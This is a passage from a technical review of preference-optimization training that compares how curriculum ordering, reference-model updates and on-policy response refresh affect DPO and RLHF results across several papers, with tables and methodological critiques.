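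On MT-Bench, ordering the pairs in stages added 0.03 to the score, and moving the reference model added another 0.49. Ordering helped more on WizardLM and UltraFeedback, where it raised the win rate by 7 and 4 points with the reference model fixed.

In the log-probability rows, the moved reference scores higher on three of the four tests, but the fixed reference scores higher on MT-Bench, 7.36 against 7.01. The paper concludes from these rows that moving the reference gives better scores and does not mention the MT-Bench exception.

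The results on OpenAssistant, with human rankings and Mistral 7B, mostly agree. Moving the reference raised MT-Bench from 5.36 to 5.71 and the WizardLM win rate from 68.0% to 81.8%. On Vicuna it made almost no difference (70.9% against 71.2%), and both staged runs scored below the pooled random-order run (73.7%). Moving the reference gave the better score in 14 of 16 comparisons across two datasets, two ways of scoring difficulty and four benchmarks, so the effect is fairly consistent in this setup.

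The individual results may be noisy. The first stage of Curri-DPO is ordinary DPO on the best-against-worst pairs, which Pattnaik and colleagues also ran as a baseline. The two have nearly the same MT-Bench score, 7.06 and 7.08, but their win rates on the UltraFeedback test set are 77.2% and 82.9%. Either the baseline trained for longer, or nearly identical runs can differ by almost six points in win rate.

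They also tested the order directly, by training Tulu-13B from hard to easy:

| Tulu-13B | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on best-against-worst pairs | 7.00 | 75.6 | 71.7 | 68.1 |
| Curri-DPO, easy to hard | 7.05 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 69.4 |
| Curri-DPO, hard to easy | 6.98 | 75.6 | 70.6 | 66.1 |

If the reversed run moved its reference model at the same points, the last two rows differ only in order, and comparing them gives the paper's best evidence that order matters. The evidence is modest, because the gaps of 5 points on Vicuna and 5.5 points on WizardLM amount to only four and twelve questions. The comparison is also with the opposite extreme, hard-to-easy, and random stages might do as well as easy-to-hard ones.

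Curri-DPO does not test random order with a moved reference. It compares orders only with a fixed reference, and compares fixed and moved references only in easy-to-hard order. The 0.49-point difference on MT-Bench could therefore come from the moved reference alone, in which case random stages with a moved reference would also have scored about 7.43. It could also depend on combining the moved reference with easy-to-hard order. A run with a fixed reference and a third of the $\beta$ would have helped too, since the idealised calculation predicts that it would match the moved reference.

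### Staged-Competence

Staged-Competence, Kumar and colleagues' best method for safety training, trains on a growing pool of data within each of three stages and moves the reference model between stages. The table compares it with their four other methods by the share of harmful responses, averaged over three training seeds and the paper's separate results on three safety benchmarks.

| Method | Reference | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Mean |
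|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Fixed | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Sorted order | Fixed | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Growing pool | Fixed | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| Curri-DPO | Moved | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Staged-Competence | Moved | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

Staged-Competence lowered the harmful response rate by 13.6 points. The growing pool with a fixed reference lowered it by 9.7 points by the paper's count, so about 70% of the improvement did not require moving the reference. Moving the reference also did little for Curri-DPO, which had the same three stages and the same updates. Curri-DPO and plain sorting were each a little over 4 points better than standard DPO.

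The remaining 4-point gap between the growing pool and Staged-Competence doesn't isolate the effect of moving the reference either. By the exposure formula, a single growing pool gives the hardest third of the pairs about 11% of all updates. Staged-Competence gives each third an equal share, so it trains three times as much on the hardest pairs. A version with three growing pools and a fixed reference would separate the effect of this extra training from the effect of moving the reference.

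The largest differences were in how far the policy moved. Staged-Competence ended with a log-probability margin between safe and unsafe responses about 2.5 times standard DPO's, and the margin jumped at each stage boundary. The share of held-out pairs on which the model preferred the safe response rose by only 1 to 3 points. Kumar and colleagues also measured, token by token, how much training lowered the log-probability of unsafe responses over the first 128 tokens. Staged-Competence's total reduction was about three times standard DPO's on all three models, and it continued well past the opening words.

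Kumar and colleagues interpret the threefold reduction as deeper alignment. But the idealised calculation also predicts a threefold reduction for three stages with a moved reference, whatever the order of the data, so a standard DPO run with $\beta$ near 0.033 might show the same thing. No such run has been done. Kumar and colleagues gave every method the same learning rate and $\beta = 0.1$, tuned only the number of stages, and argued that any difference would then come from the curriculum. However, keeping $\beta$ fixed doesn't keep the strength of the constraint fixed when one method moves its reference and another doesn't. The one exception to the shared settings was on Yi, where Staged-Competence trained for four epochs per stage instead of five because five had slightly degraded quality.

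The extra movement slightly reduced accuracy on some general tests. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points relative to standard DPO. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, fell by 3.2 points on Llama 3 and rose slightly on the other two models. The models almost never refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The average success rate across five kinds of adversarial attack fell from 37.4% to 20.9%.

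The gains were much smaller on the original releases, which still had their safety guardrails. There, standard DPO already gave harmful answers to fewer than 7% of prompts on every benchmark, and the biggest improvement was from 6.7% to 3.8%. The paper's limitations appendix lists three other issues but doesn't mention the shared $\beta$. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, the difficulty scores came from one small text encoder, and all the runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Nobody has tested whether the advantage holds under full fine-tuning. LoRA limits how much the policy can change, so a moved reference would leave more room for drift with full fine-tuning.

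### Moving the reference when the data is in random order

Kim and colleagues tested the combination missing from both of these papers. They split the data into two steps and used the model from the first step as the reference for the second. They argue that the reference acts as a lower bound, because DPO trains the policy to separate the two responses by more than the reference does. Each new reference therefore raises that bound. The first step raised the average log-probability difference on the second step's data, which the model had not yet seen, from −38.6 to −25.1.

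For the easy-to-hard version, they ranked whole datasets by how often the starting model already preferred the chosen response. That put about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca first and about 60,000 from UltraFeedback second. These are the scores for SOLAR 10.7B, averaged over four multiple-choice tests:

| Training | Average score | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 69.51 | 58.80 |
| Standard DPO on all the data | 72.67 | 67.90 |
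| Two random steps, moved reference | 72.56 | 67.81 |
| Two easy-to-hard steps, moved reference | 74.31 | 72.45 |

With random steps, moving the reference had no effect. The ordered version scored 1.75 points higher than the random one, and about two thirds of that gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The order here is only a matter of which of two datasets comes first, so the gain might come from finishing on UltraFeedback rather than from starting with easy pairs. The paper doesn't report a run with the two datasets swapped or an ordered run with a fixed reference.

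Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, moved the reference during ordinary training with no curriculum at all. They call the method TR-DPO, after trust-region optimization, which takes limited steps and then moves the limit. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps. A soft update blends the two sets of parameters at every step:

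$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\, \pi_\theta + (1-\alpha)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

On Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback, hard updates every 32 steps gave a length-controlled win rate of 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.2% for DPO, and a win rate of 20.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 15.9%. Soft updates did about as well. But the DPO scores come from an earlier paper, and Gao and colleagues used the same ones as their baseline. Starting from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, hard updates gained 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and nothing on Arena-Hard.

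The TR-DPO experiments with Pythia, an older family of models, include their own DPO baselines, and the results are weaker. GPT-4 compared TR-DPO with DPO on 500 prompts for three model sizes, two tasks and both kinds of update. TR-DPO won 8 of the 12 comparisons. The settings $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\tau = 512$ were chosen on the smallest model, and all four losses were on the larger two.

Updating the reference model can explain little of at least one reported win. The summarization task had 73,396 training pairs, and the paper lists one epoch with batches of 128, which makes about 573 steps. With an update every 512 steps, the reference changes only once, with about 61 steps left and the learning rate close to zero. TR-DPO still beat DPO on that task by 47.4% to 42.0% with the smallest model and by 49.4% to 41.0% with the middle one. If those settings are right, the two methods were nearly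 identical, and differences of 5 to 8 points can arise by chance.

The best update frequency varied widely. On the dialogue task, one or two updates in the whole run worked best, and TR-DPO lost to DPO by 51.0% to 29.6% when it updated every 64 steps. On Llama 3, updating every 32 steps, or about 14 times in the run, gave the best results. Intervals below 16 steps made training unstable, as did $\alpha = 0.9$, although $\alpha = 0.8$ was the best soft setting on that model. If the soft update runs at every step, a reference with $\alpha = 0.8$ trails the policy by a fraction of a step, so nearly every weight stays at 0.5 and the loss hardly restrains the policy.

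The paper's most interesting evidence is on whether moving the reference is the same as lowering $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B at several values of $\beta$, with and without reference updates, and compared answer quality at equal KL divergence from the starting model. DPO with $\beta = 0.01$ and TR-DPO with $\beta = 0.03$ moved about equally far from that model. The TR-DPO run, on dialogue, had three stages because it used hard updates every 512 steps, so the idealised calculation gives it an effective $\beta$ of exactly $0.03/3 = 0.01$. This is what the theory predicts, though the match may be a coincidence.

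At that equal distance, GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's answers higher, and both chosen and rejected responses kept higher probabilities. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that lowering $\beta$ isn't enough to match a moved reference. They argue that DPO can get stuck in likelihood displacement because the loss flattens as the margins grow, and that resetting the reference makes the loss curved again. The ratings come from 150 provocative prompts and one small model, so the result needs repeating on a current model.

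### Updating the reference when the policy has drifted

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* uses a third rule, a threshold $\delta$ on the policy's drift in KL divergence, which it checks every 100 steps using the last 100 batches. In principle this adapts the number of updates to the speed of learning, so a stage that barely changes the policy triggers none. For the best fixed path through its grid, the results for three thresholds were:

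| Threshold $\delta$ | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8.42 | 40.1 |
| 0.05 | 8.48 | 41.2 |
| 0.10 | 8.35 | 39.2 |

All three beat standard DPO (8.15 and 35.2) by more than they differ from one another, so the exact threshold matters less than the method's other changes. No run keeps the reference fixed, so the table can't show whether moving it helps.

The rule is also hard to reproduce. The KL divergence is defined over responses sampled from the policy, but to save compute the paper reuses log-probabilities that the DPO loss already needs, which are for the responses in the dataset. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. The average change is then negative and never crosses a positive threshold, however far the policy has drifted. The paper also doesn't say whether $\delta$ applies per token or per response. A total of 0.05 over a whole response is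 a tiny change, so a per-response threshold would probably trigger an update at almost every check.

In the random-stage control, which used the same update rule, MT-Bench was 8.08, slightly below standard DPO.

Together, the five papers cover the four combinations of order and reference, but no single paper covers them all:

| Paper and measure | Random order, fixed | Random order, moved | Easy to hard, fixed | Easy to hard, moved |
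|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattnaik and colleagues, MT-Bench | 6.91 | | 6.94 | 7.43 |
| Kumar and colleagues, harmful responses (lower is better) | 23.5 | | 13.9 | 9.9 |
| Kim and colleagues, four-test average | 72.67 | 72.56 | | 74.31 |
| *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, MT-Bench | 8.15 | 8.08 | | 8.48 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2 | 27.7 | | |

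Of the three papers that moved the reference with randomly ordered data, two found no benefit, and the third measured its large gain against a borrowed baseline. This makes it less likely that a moved reference alone explains the curriculum results. It doesn't show that a curriculum needs a moved reference, because the two papers that found no benefit have no easy-to-hard run with a fixed reference. In the two papers that include such a run, a fixed reference kept most of the gain on safety but almost none on MT-Bench.

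The papers' settings may explain some of the disagreement. Moving the reference should help most when $\beta$ is high and the weights have fallen far, and least when $\beta$ is low. None of the curriculum papers tuned $\beta$ separately for fixed and moved references.

### Choosing a rule

The cheapest first step is to tune $\beta$ with a fixed reference. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that lowering $\beta$ generally improved two 7-billion-parameter models on AlpacaEval 2, until the constraint became too weak. If a developer hasn't found that point yet, a moved reference may only be a roundabout way of getting there. A fixed reference is also simpler to run. Its log-probabilities need computing only once, while a moving one has to stay in memory. (The extra time is small, and Gorbatovski and colleagues measured an increase of 3% to 4% for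 DPO.)

Next, the developer can check whether a reset would make a difference by computing the gradient weights of the stage's pairs under the current reference. This takes one pass over the pairs before each new stage. If the average weight is around 0.45, replacing the reference changes almost nothing. If it is around 0.1, the value of a reset depends on whether the policy already gives the chosen responses higher probability than the rejected ones. If it does, the policy has little left to learn from these pairs, and a reset would use updates to widen margins that are already large. If it doesn't, the fixed reference is keeping updates small on pairs the policy hasn't learned, and moving the reference makes sense.

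If the reference model is updated during training, it is reasonable to do so at stage boundaries and to begin with two updates. The policy should start each stage as an exact copy of the new reference. Kim and colleagues tried restarting the policy from the original model at each step while the reference advanced, and the loss began much higher because the policy started from an earlier model than its reference.

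A fair comparison also has to account for the change in effective $\beta$. One way is to give the staged run a larger $\beta$, since three stages at $\beta = 0.3$ should move the policy about as far as one run with a fixed reference at $\beta = 0.1$. Another is to train a second fixed-reference baseline at $\beta/3$. If the staged run beats both baselines, moving the reference does more than loosen the constraint.

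*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compromises between keeping the reference and moving it. It holds the policy near a mixture of the original reference and the current policy, proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. (This $\alpha$ is the weight on the original model, unlike the one in TR-DPO.) For a fixed reward, each round keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the margin so far and adds a fixed amount. With a reward difference of 1, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the margins after successive rounds are 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. With a fully moved reference, they would be 10, 20, 30 and so on, without limit. The method is for RLHF, but the same mixture could serve as a DPO reference, and it would suit runs with many stages, where a fully moved reference would drift furthest.

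### Signs of too much drift

Moving the reference model makes drift harder to see. The KL divergence from the reference drops to zero each time the current policy becomes the new reference, so the logged value can stay small even when the policy is far from where it began. The developer should keep the original supervised fine-tuned model and measure the KL divergence from it throughout training, on responses sampled from the policy.

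A fall in the log-probabilities of chosen responses on held-out pairs, relative to the original model, is an early warning. It suggests likelihood displacement, in which the lost probability goes to text in neither response. General ability is also worth monitoring. MMLU scores fell by up to 3 points under Staged-Competence, which is a small drop, but that method moved its reference only twice.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that updating the reference model every round beat keeping it fixed by a large margin on mathematics problems, which the paper explains by the updates in effect removing the KL penalty. However, the variety of the model's solutions fell rapidly. Sampling ten answers to each of a few hundred prompts after every stage, and measuring how much the answers overlap, can show whether this is happening in a given run. Less variety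 may be fine for problems with one right answer, but it is a loss for open-ended writing.

A reference model can also be unsuitable because it has already trained on the pairs it will score. When Kim and colleagues measured their second-step model on the data from that step, the average log-probability difference was 84.35, compared with −25.1 before the step. They interpreted this as overfitting. Using such a model as the reference would push the policy to widen an already extreme gap. This can happen when a curriculum repeats pairs after an update, or when someone picks a published model as the reference without knowing its training data.

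Scores that rise and then fall from stage to stage are the clearest sign of an unnecessary reference update. Pattnaik and colleagues extended Curri-DPO from three stages to six by using every possible pair of the four responses. The MT-Bench score reached 7.46 after the fourth stage, then fell to 7.41 after the fifth and 7.32 after the sixth. Saving a checkpoint after each stage and scoring it on held-out prompts makes it possible to return to the best one and see which update was unnecessary.

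## Refreshing responses from the model in training

The boundary between two stages is also a natural point at which to replace the training responses. Preference pairs go out of date as the policy learns, because they keep showing it mistakes that it has stopped making and contain none of its new ones. On-policy refresh replaces them with pairs built from the current policy's responses. (Xiao and colleagues built such pairs only once, before training.)

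Refresh changes the difficulty of the data even when nobody has planned a curriculum.

### One round of the loop

A round of iterative training has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score the responses with a reward model, a judge or human raters.
4. Build preference pairs from the scored responses.
5. Train the policy on the pairs, and start the next round with the result.

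A curriculum can enter at steps 1, 4 or 5. At step 1, it determines which prompts the policy works on in that round. In the formal version of the loop in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), each round instead draws its prompts at random from one fixed distribution.

At step 4, a curriculum determines which responses to compare. Five responses make ten possible pairs, from an obvious best-against-worst pair to near ties. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trains models that take images and text, compared several rules for choosing pairs. Choosing the pair with the largest reward margin gave the best overall score, 61.01 against 59.96 for one alternative.

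*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) selects the pair of responses expected to be most informative. Its reward model has an ensemble of 100 small networks that each predict which response a person would choose, and the method requests a preference label for the pair on which those predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the method ranked "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair and "positive" against "Neutral." as the most informative. A large score gap doesn't make a pair informative, because the reward model may already predict the winner with confidence.

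At step 5, a curriculum sets the order of the pairs within the round. Any of the schedules for a fixed dataset can work on this smaller set of pairs. Developers also decide whether to reuse pairs from earlier rounds. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), an open recipe for the loop, trains each round on all pairs collected so far. If the two responses in newer pairs are closer in quality than those in older pairs, this works like a growing-pool curriculum without a scheduler.

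### How a prompt's place in the order flips

Suppose one prompt asks for a Python function that converts dates between formats, and another asks for a polite email declining an invitation. In each round, the policy writes five responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores each response out of ten.

| Prompt | Round 1 scores | Mean | Gap | Round 2 scores | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
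| Date function | 2, 3, 3, 4, 8 | 4.0 | 6 | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8.0 | 2 |
| Email | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 2 | 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 6.6 | 3 |

In round 1, only one of the five date functions is any good, so sorting by mean reward ranks the date function as the harder prompt and puts it last. By round 2 the policy writes the function reliably, so the date function is the easier prompt and goes first. If the pairs are instead sorted by the gap between the best and worst response, the date function supplies the easier pair in round 1 and the harder pair in round 2.

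A developer who computed mean rewards only once, before training, would hold the date function back until the end, when the policy has little left to learn from it. The date function's labels also became noisier because the policy got better at the task. If the scores were Bradley-Terry rewards, the label on its best-against-worst pair would be right 99.8% of the time in round 1 and 88% in round 2.

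The reward gap between the best and worst responses depends on how much the policy's responses vary in quality and how many the developer samples. If rewards are normally distributed, the average gap is about 2.3 standard deviations for five samples and 3.7 for twenty. Sampling more responses in later rounds therefore widens the gap even if the policy hasn't changed, which makes fixed thresholds such as MixDPO's cutoff unreliable.

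With so few samples, an order can also flip by chance. The difference between the two means in round 1 is 2.0, with a standard error of about 1.1.

### Refresh usually arrives with a moved reference

Many iterative recipes replace the reference model and the responses together. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain the features inside other language models, using two rounds of DPO. In the first round, the supervised fine-tuned model both generates the responses and serves as the reference. In the second round, the model from the first round does both. Any gain in the second round could come from the fresher pairs, from the looser constraint that results from updating the reference (the $\beta/K$ effect), or from more training.

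Updating the reference model also changes the objective, because the DPO loss includes that model's log-probabilities. *TPMM-DPO* warns that this can make performance oscillate from round to round. If a developer also makes the prompts harder between rounds, an oscillation caused by the new reference can be mistaken for an effect of the harder prompts.

The weight reset makes it worse to keep old pairs. Once the reference changes, the date function's pair from round 1, with scores 8 and 2, again trains the policy strongly against a response it no longer writes.

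A developer can vary how often the responses are refreshed and how the reference policy is updated independently. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes repeated rounds of IPO, a relative of DPO that pulls each margin toward a fixed target instead of always rewarding a larger one. It uses separate settings for the two changes: $\alpha$ runs from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a reference that is always the latest policy, and $\lambda$ is the share of the data that comes from the current policy. A developer can run the four combinations of high and low settings with prompts in random order before adding a curriculum to the best one.

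*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) comes close to testing refreshed responses with a fixed reference. It uses repeated cycles of DPO to give a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a persona, such as one that believes it is lucky. In one setup, every cycle restarted from the original model, which was also the reference. Neither of the two traits tested this way grew stronger over the cycles. This fits the idealised calculation for a fixed reference, in which only the last round affects the result. If that calculation holds, gains that accumulate over rounds depend on carrying forward the policy, the reference or the old data.

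### From weekly crowdwork to open recipes

Anthropic's early assistant models made the iterative loop well known. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) called it iterated online RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Roughly every week, they had crowdworkers compare responses from the best policy they could train, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained only on the original data. Bai and colleagues worried that RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, which would limit how much could be learned from each new batch of comparisons.

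Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) added an explicit curriculum, which an appendix calls a "curriculum annotation strategy". Annotators wrote prompts as well as comparing responses. Meta first asked them to keep prompts "relatively simple", and later to move toward more complex prompts and new skills. Responses to prompts in later batches got lower reward-model scores, which Meta took as a sign that the prompts had become harder.

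The pairs also became harder. Over 14 weekly batches, the share of comparisons that annotators rated as "negligibly better" or unsure rose sharply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. The appendix attributes this to better models, since two good responses are hard to tell apart. The annotators' more complex prompts may have contributed, but the data don't separate the two causes.

The appendix does not compare this strategy with random or hard-first prompts, so we know that Meta used a curriculum but not whether it helped. The first five batches held less than 10% of the 1.4 million comparisons and the last three held 45%, so most of the data came from the late, harder part of the schedule. By contrast, most updates on the growing pool in Kumar and colleagues' DPO experiments use easy pairs. Meta also kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the mixture throughout, according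 to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*.

For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds and made the prompts more complex after each one, targeting areas where the model lagged. This is an adaptive form of easy-to-hard ordering, though the paper presents it as part of quality control for annotation.

More recent open recipes vary in how much they refresh responses. *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centered models with up to 70 billion parameters, was trained using DPO with a fixed reference on more than 200,000 pairs labelled by a judge. The models were also trained with GRPO, which samples new responses at every step. The paper uses "curriculum" for the sequence of training phases, from continued pretraining to preference alignment, not for an order of pairs.

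*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* splits its preference data into three parts and trains on them in sequence, which gave a better overall score than single-stage DPO. That comparison is between one stage and three, so it can't show whether the order of the parts mattered.

### How much refresh gains with prompts in random order

Asghari and colleagues measured the value of refresh without a prompt curriculum. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts in random order, with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro standing in for human raters. They compared four methods:

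- Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons on responses from the starting policy.
- Periodic RLHF samples from the newest policy after every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons. It then retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data so far.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every batch of 64 comparisons.
- Information-directed exploration is online RLHF with pairs chosen by the ensemble's disagreement.

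All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF. With information-directed exploration, fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Moving the reference model can't explain the difference, because all four methods hold the policy near a moving average of its own past parameters. Neither can the choice of prompts, which Asghari and colleagues leave to future work. The simulated rater also graded the final models, which probably favors methods that learn its preferences quickly. The paper's larger figure, a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million comparisons, is an extrapolation.

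Online training can also collapse. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then fell sharply. A lower learning rate delayed the fall but cost performance. The researchers fixed it with a small change to the signal that reinforces each response $Y$ when the method compares it with $Y'$:

$$p(Y \succ Y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's estimate that $Y$ wins, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The method trains on each pair in both directions. Without $\epsilon$, training pushes one response's likelihood up exactly as strongly as it pushes the other's down, much as in DPO. Adding $\epsilon$ pushes both likelihoods up slightly, which may counter the kind of likelihood displacement that affects DPO.

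In an online loop, an easy-to-hard order that only makes the policy change more slowly would delay collapse and look like an improvement. The baseline should therefore be stable before a curriculum is compared with it.

### Choosing prompts as the policy improves

The most detailed results on online prompt curricula come from reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new responses at every step and there are no stored preference pairs. These results show what a scheduler can do when it adapts to the current policy, but they are only indirect evidence about DPO.

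Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, call their method AdaRFT and test it on mathematics problems with checkable answers. A 7-billion-parameter model attempts each problem 128 times, and the percentage of failures is the problem's difficulty. AdaRFT never recomputes these scores. Instead it moves a target difficulty $T$, which starts at 0, and trains each step on the 1,024 problems closest to the target. After each step it updates the target from the average reward $\bar{R}$, which is the share of correct answers:

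$$T \leftarrow T + 50 \tanh\big(2(\bar{R} - 0.5)\big)$$

AdaRFT also keeps $T$ within the range of difficulties in the data. $T$ rises by 19 points if the policy solves 70% of a batch and falls by 19 if it solves 30%. Outdated difficulty scores matter less than in a fixed schedule because AdaRFT needs only the relative difficulty of the problems to stay roughly right.

Shi and colleagues trained two Qwen models on three datasets with different mixes of difficulty. Ordinary PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, needed 27% to 72% more steps to match the accuracy that AdaRFT had reached partway through training. At the end of training, AdaRFT averaged 0.7 to 3.9 points higher on six mathematics benchmarks. Much of that gain comes from very small tests. With the smaller model and an even mix of difficulty, 87% of the 3.9-point gain comes from two benchmarks with a total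 of 70 problems. With the larger model on the same dataset, 94% of the gain comes from one test of 40 problems.

A target success rate of 0.5 worked better than 0.2 or 0.8. The paper describes a target of 0.2 as giving the model problems that are too easy, but under the paper's own update rule, that target should make the problems harder until the policy solves only a fifth of them. The paper may have swapped the labels for the two extremes, but that wouldn't affect the result for 0.5.

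Much of the benefit of an adaptive curriculum may come from skipping prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. A DPO loop with a reward model has fewer such prompts, so it may gain less from the curriculum.

Liu, Huo and colleagues, in *MRACL*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, worked closer to ordinary preference training. They used 15,000 UltraFeedback prompts and a large Qwen3 model that scores each response from 0 to 10 on helpfulness, truthfulness, instruction following and uncertainty. Before training, the policy answers each prompt four times, and the average scores give the prompt a position in a four-dimensional reward space. The center of all the positions stands for the model's current ability. Each prompt then gets a priority score, with lower values more likely to enter the next batch:

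$$\text{SP} = (1-\tau)\, W_{\text{distance}} + \tau\, W_{\text{direction}} - \gamma\, W_{\text{change}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the fraction of training completed and $\gamma$ is a constant. $W_{\text{distance}}$ is small for prompts near the center, and $W_{\text{direction}}$ is small for prompts whose scores are still low and balanced across the four dimensions. $W_{\text{change}}$ is large when a prompt's scores have recently risen. Early batches therefore favor prompts of average difficulty for the model, and late batches favor hard ones. A separate bonus brings back prompts that the method has rarely used.

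The reinforcement learning step produces new scores without extra computation, but only for the prompts in the batch. In a run of 120 batches of 256, the average prompt gets new scores about twice, and a prompt that the method does not select keeps its old scores.

Liu and colleagues report that their method converged 1.62 times faster than DUMP, an adaptive curriculum they treat as the state of the art, and 2.55 times faster than training without a curriculum. These figures refer to how quickly the reward rose. For an independent check, they had another model, DeepSeek-R1, compare each method's responses with the starting model's on 400 new prompts. These are the average win rates:

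| Method | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 56.4 | 57.4 |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| AdaRFT | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| DUMP | 55.4 | 60.0 |
| SpeedRL | 56.0 | 60.9 |
| MRACL | 59.1 | 63.1 |

MRACL has the highest win rate at both points. The fixed easy-to-hard order does slightly worse than no curriculum, and AdaRFT does about the same. For both, reward rose quickly for the first 40 steps and then declined as the prompts got harder, much as Gao and colleagues saw in sorted DPO runs. Gaps of a point or two mean little with 400 prompts, but these results don't suggest that a difficulty order computed before training helps on open-ended prompts.

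Swapping the weights $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, which introduces hard prompts early, slowed convergence and lowered the final reward. Some easy-to-hard ordering therefore seems to matter in this method, provided that the scores change with the policy.

### Keeping solved prompts in the mix

*Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, a Stanford student project by Li, suggests a different explanation for why prompt curricula help or hurt. Li trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The study is very small, with one training seed and 50 test prompts.

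The training method was RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The static curriculum used only three-number puzzles for the first half of training and the full mixture afterwards. The adaptive curriculum favored puzzles that the model solved about half the time. These are the shares of correct answers:

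| Prompt order | All puzzles | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 53.0% | 74.2% | 33.4% |
| Static, easy to hard | 56.2% | 76.8% | 37.3% |
| Adaptive | 39.3% | 54.9% | 24.8% |

The static curriculum's gain of 3.2 points could easily be due to chance, since the experiment used one seed and 50 prompts. The paper's conclusion gives the gain as 9 points, which contradicts its own results. Li attributes the adaptive curriculum's collapse to forgetting. Once the model solved a puzzle reliably, the sampler rarely chose it again, and the skill decayed. The static curriculum kept the easy puzzles in the mixture to the end. On this account, keeping solved puzzles in the mixture matters more than the order in which difficulty rises.

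The explanation is plausible but has two problems. Accuracy also fell on four-number puzzles, which the adaptive sampler should have favored. The sampler also gave unseen puzzles a weight of 4.0 and used puzzles at most 0.3. The run drew 12,800 puzzles, and the public Countdown dataset has about 490,000. If the project sampled from all of it, the model almost never saw the same puzzle twice, so lowering the weight of solved puzzles could hardly have caused the collapse. An unlucky run is then a serious possibility. Repeating the experiment with several seeds, and with solved puzzles put back, would test the explanation.

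Li also applied the static curriculum to IPO on fixed preference pairs, and accuracy went from 36.5% to 36.7%. This is a rare side-by-side test of the same difficulty order in an online and an offline method. The IPO result is consistent with the null result Xiao and colleagues got from sorting prompts in DPO, but the test set is so small that it can rule out only a large effect.

### When to rescore

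In an iterative loop, a developer can compute each prompt's new mean reward and gap from the responses already sampled for training. The developer should use those scores to order the pairs within the round and sample the same number of responses per prompt every round so that the gaps stay comparable.

Prompts left out of a round have outdated scores, because they were scored with an older policy. In MRACL's setup, scoring 15,000 prompts took about 2 hours and training took about 10, so each full rescoring would add about 20% to the training time. A full rescoring after the first round is usually worth the time, since the policy tends to change most at the start. After that, the developer can rescore a few hundred prompts between rounds and compare their new ranking with the old one. Another full rescoring makes sense when the two rankings agree clearly less than rankings from two separate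 scorings of the same policy do.

### How much old data to keep

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared three ways of handling old comparisons over four rounds. In each round, they trained a new reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a constant-size sample from all rounds. Using all comparisons worked best. The constant-size sample was only slightly better than the newest data alone, so most of the benefit came from having more comparisons rather than older ones. Gains shrank after the third round.

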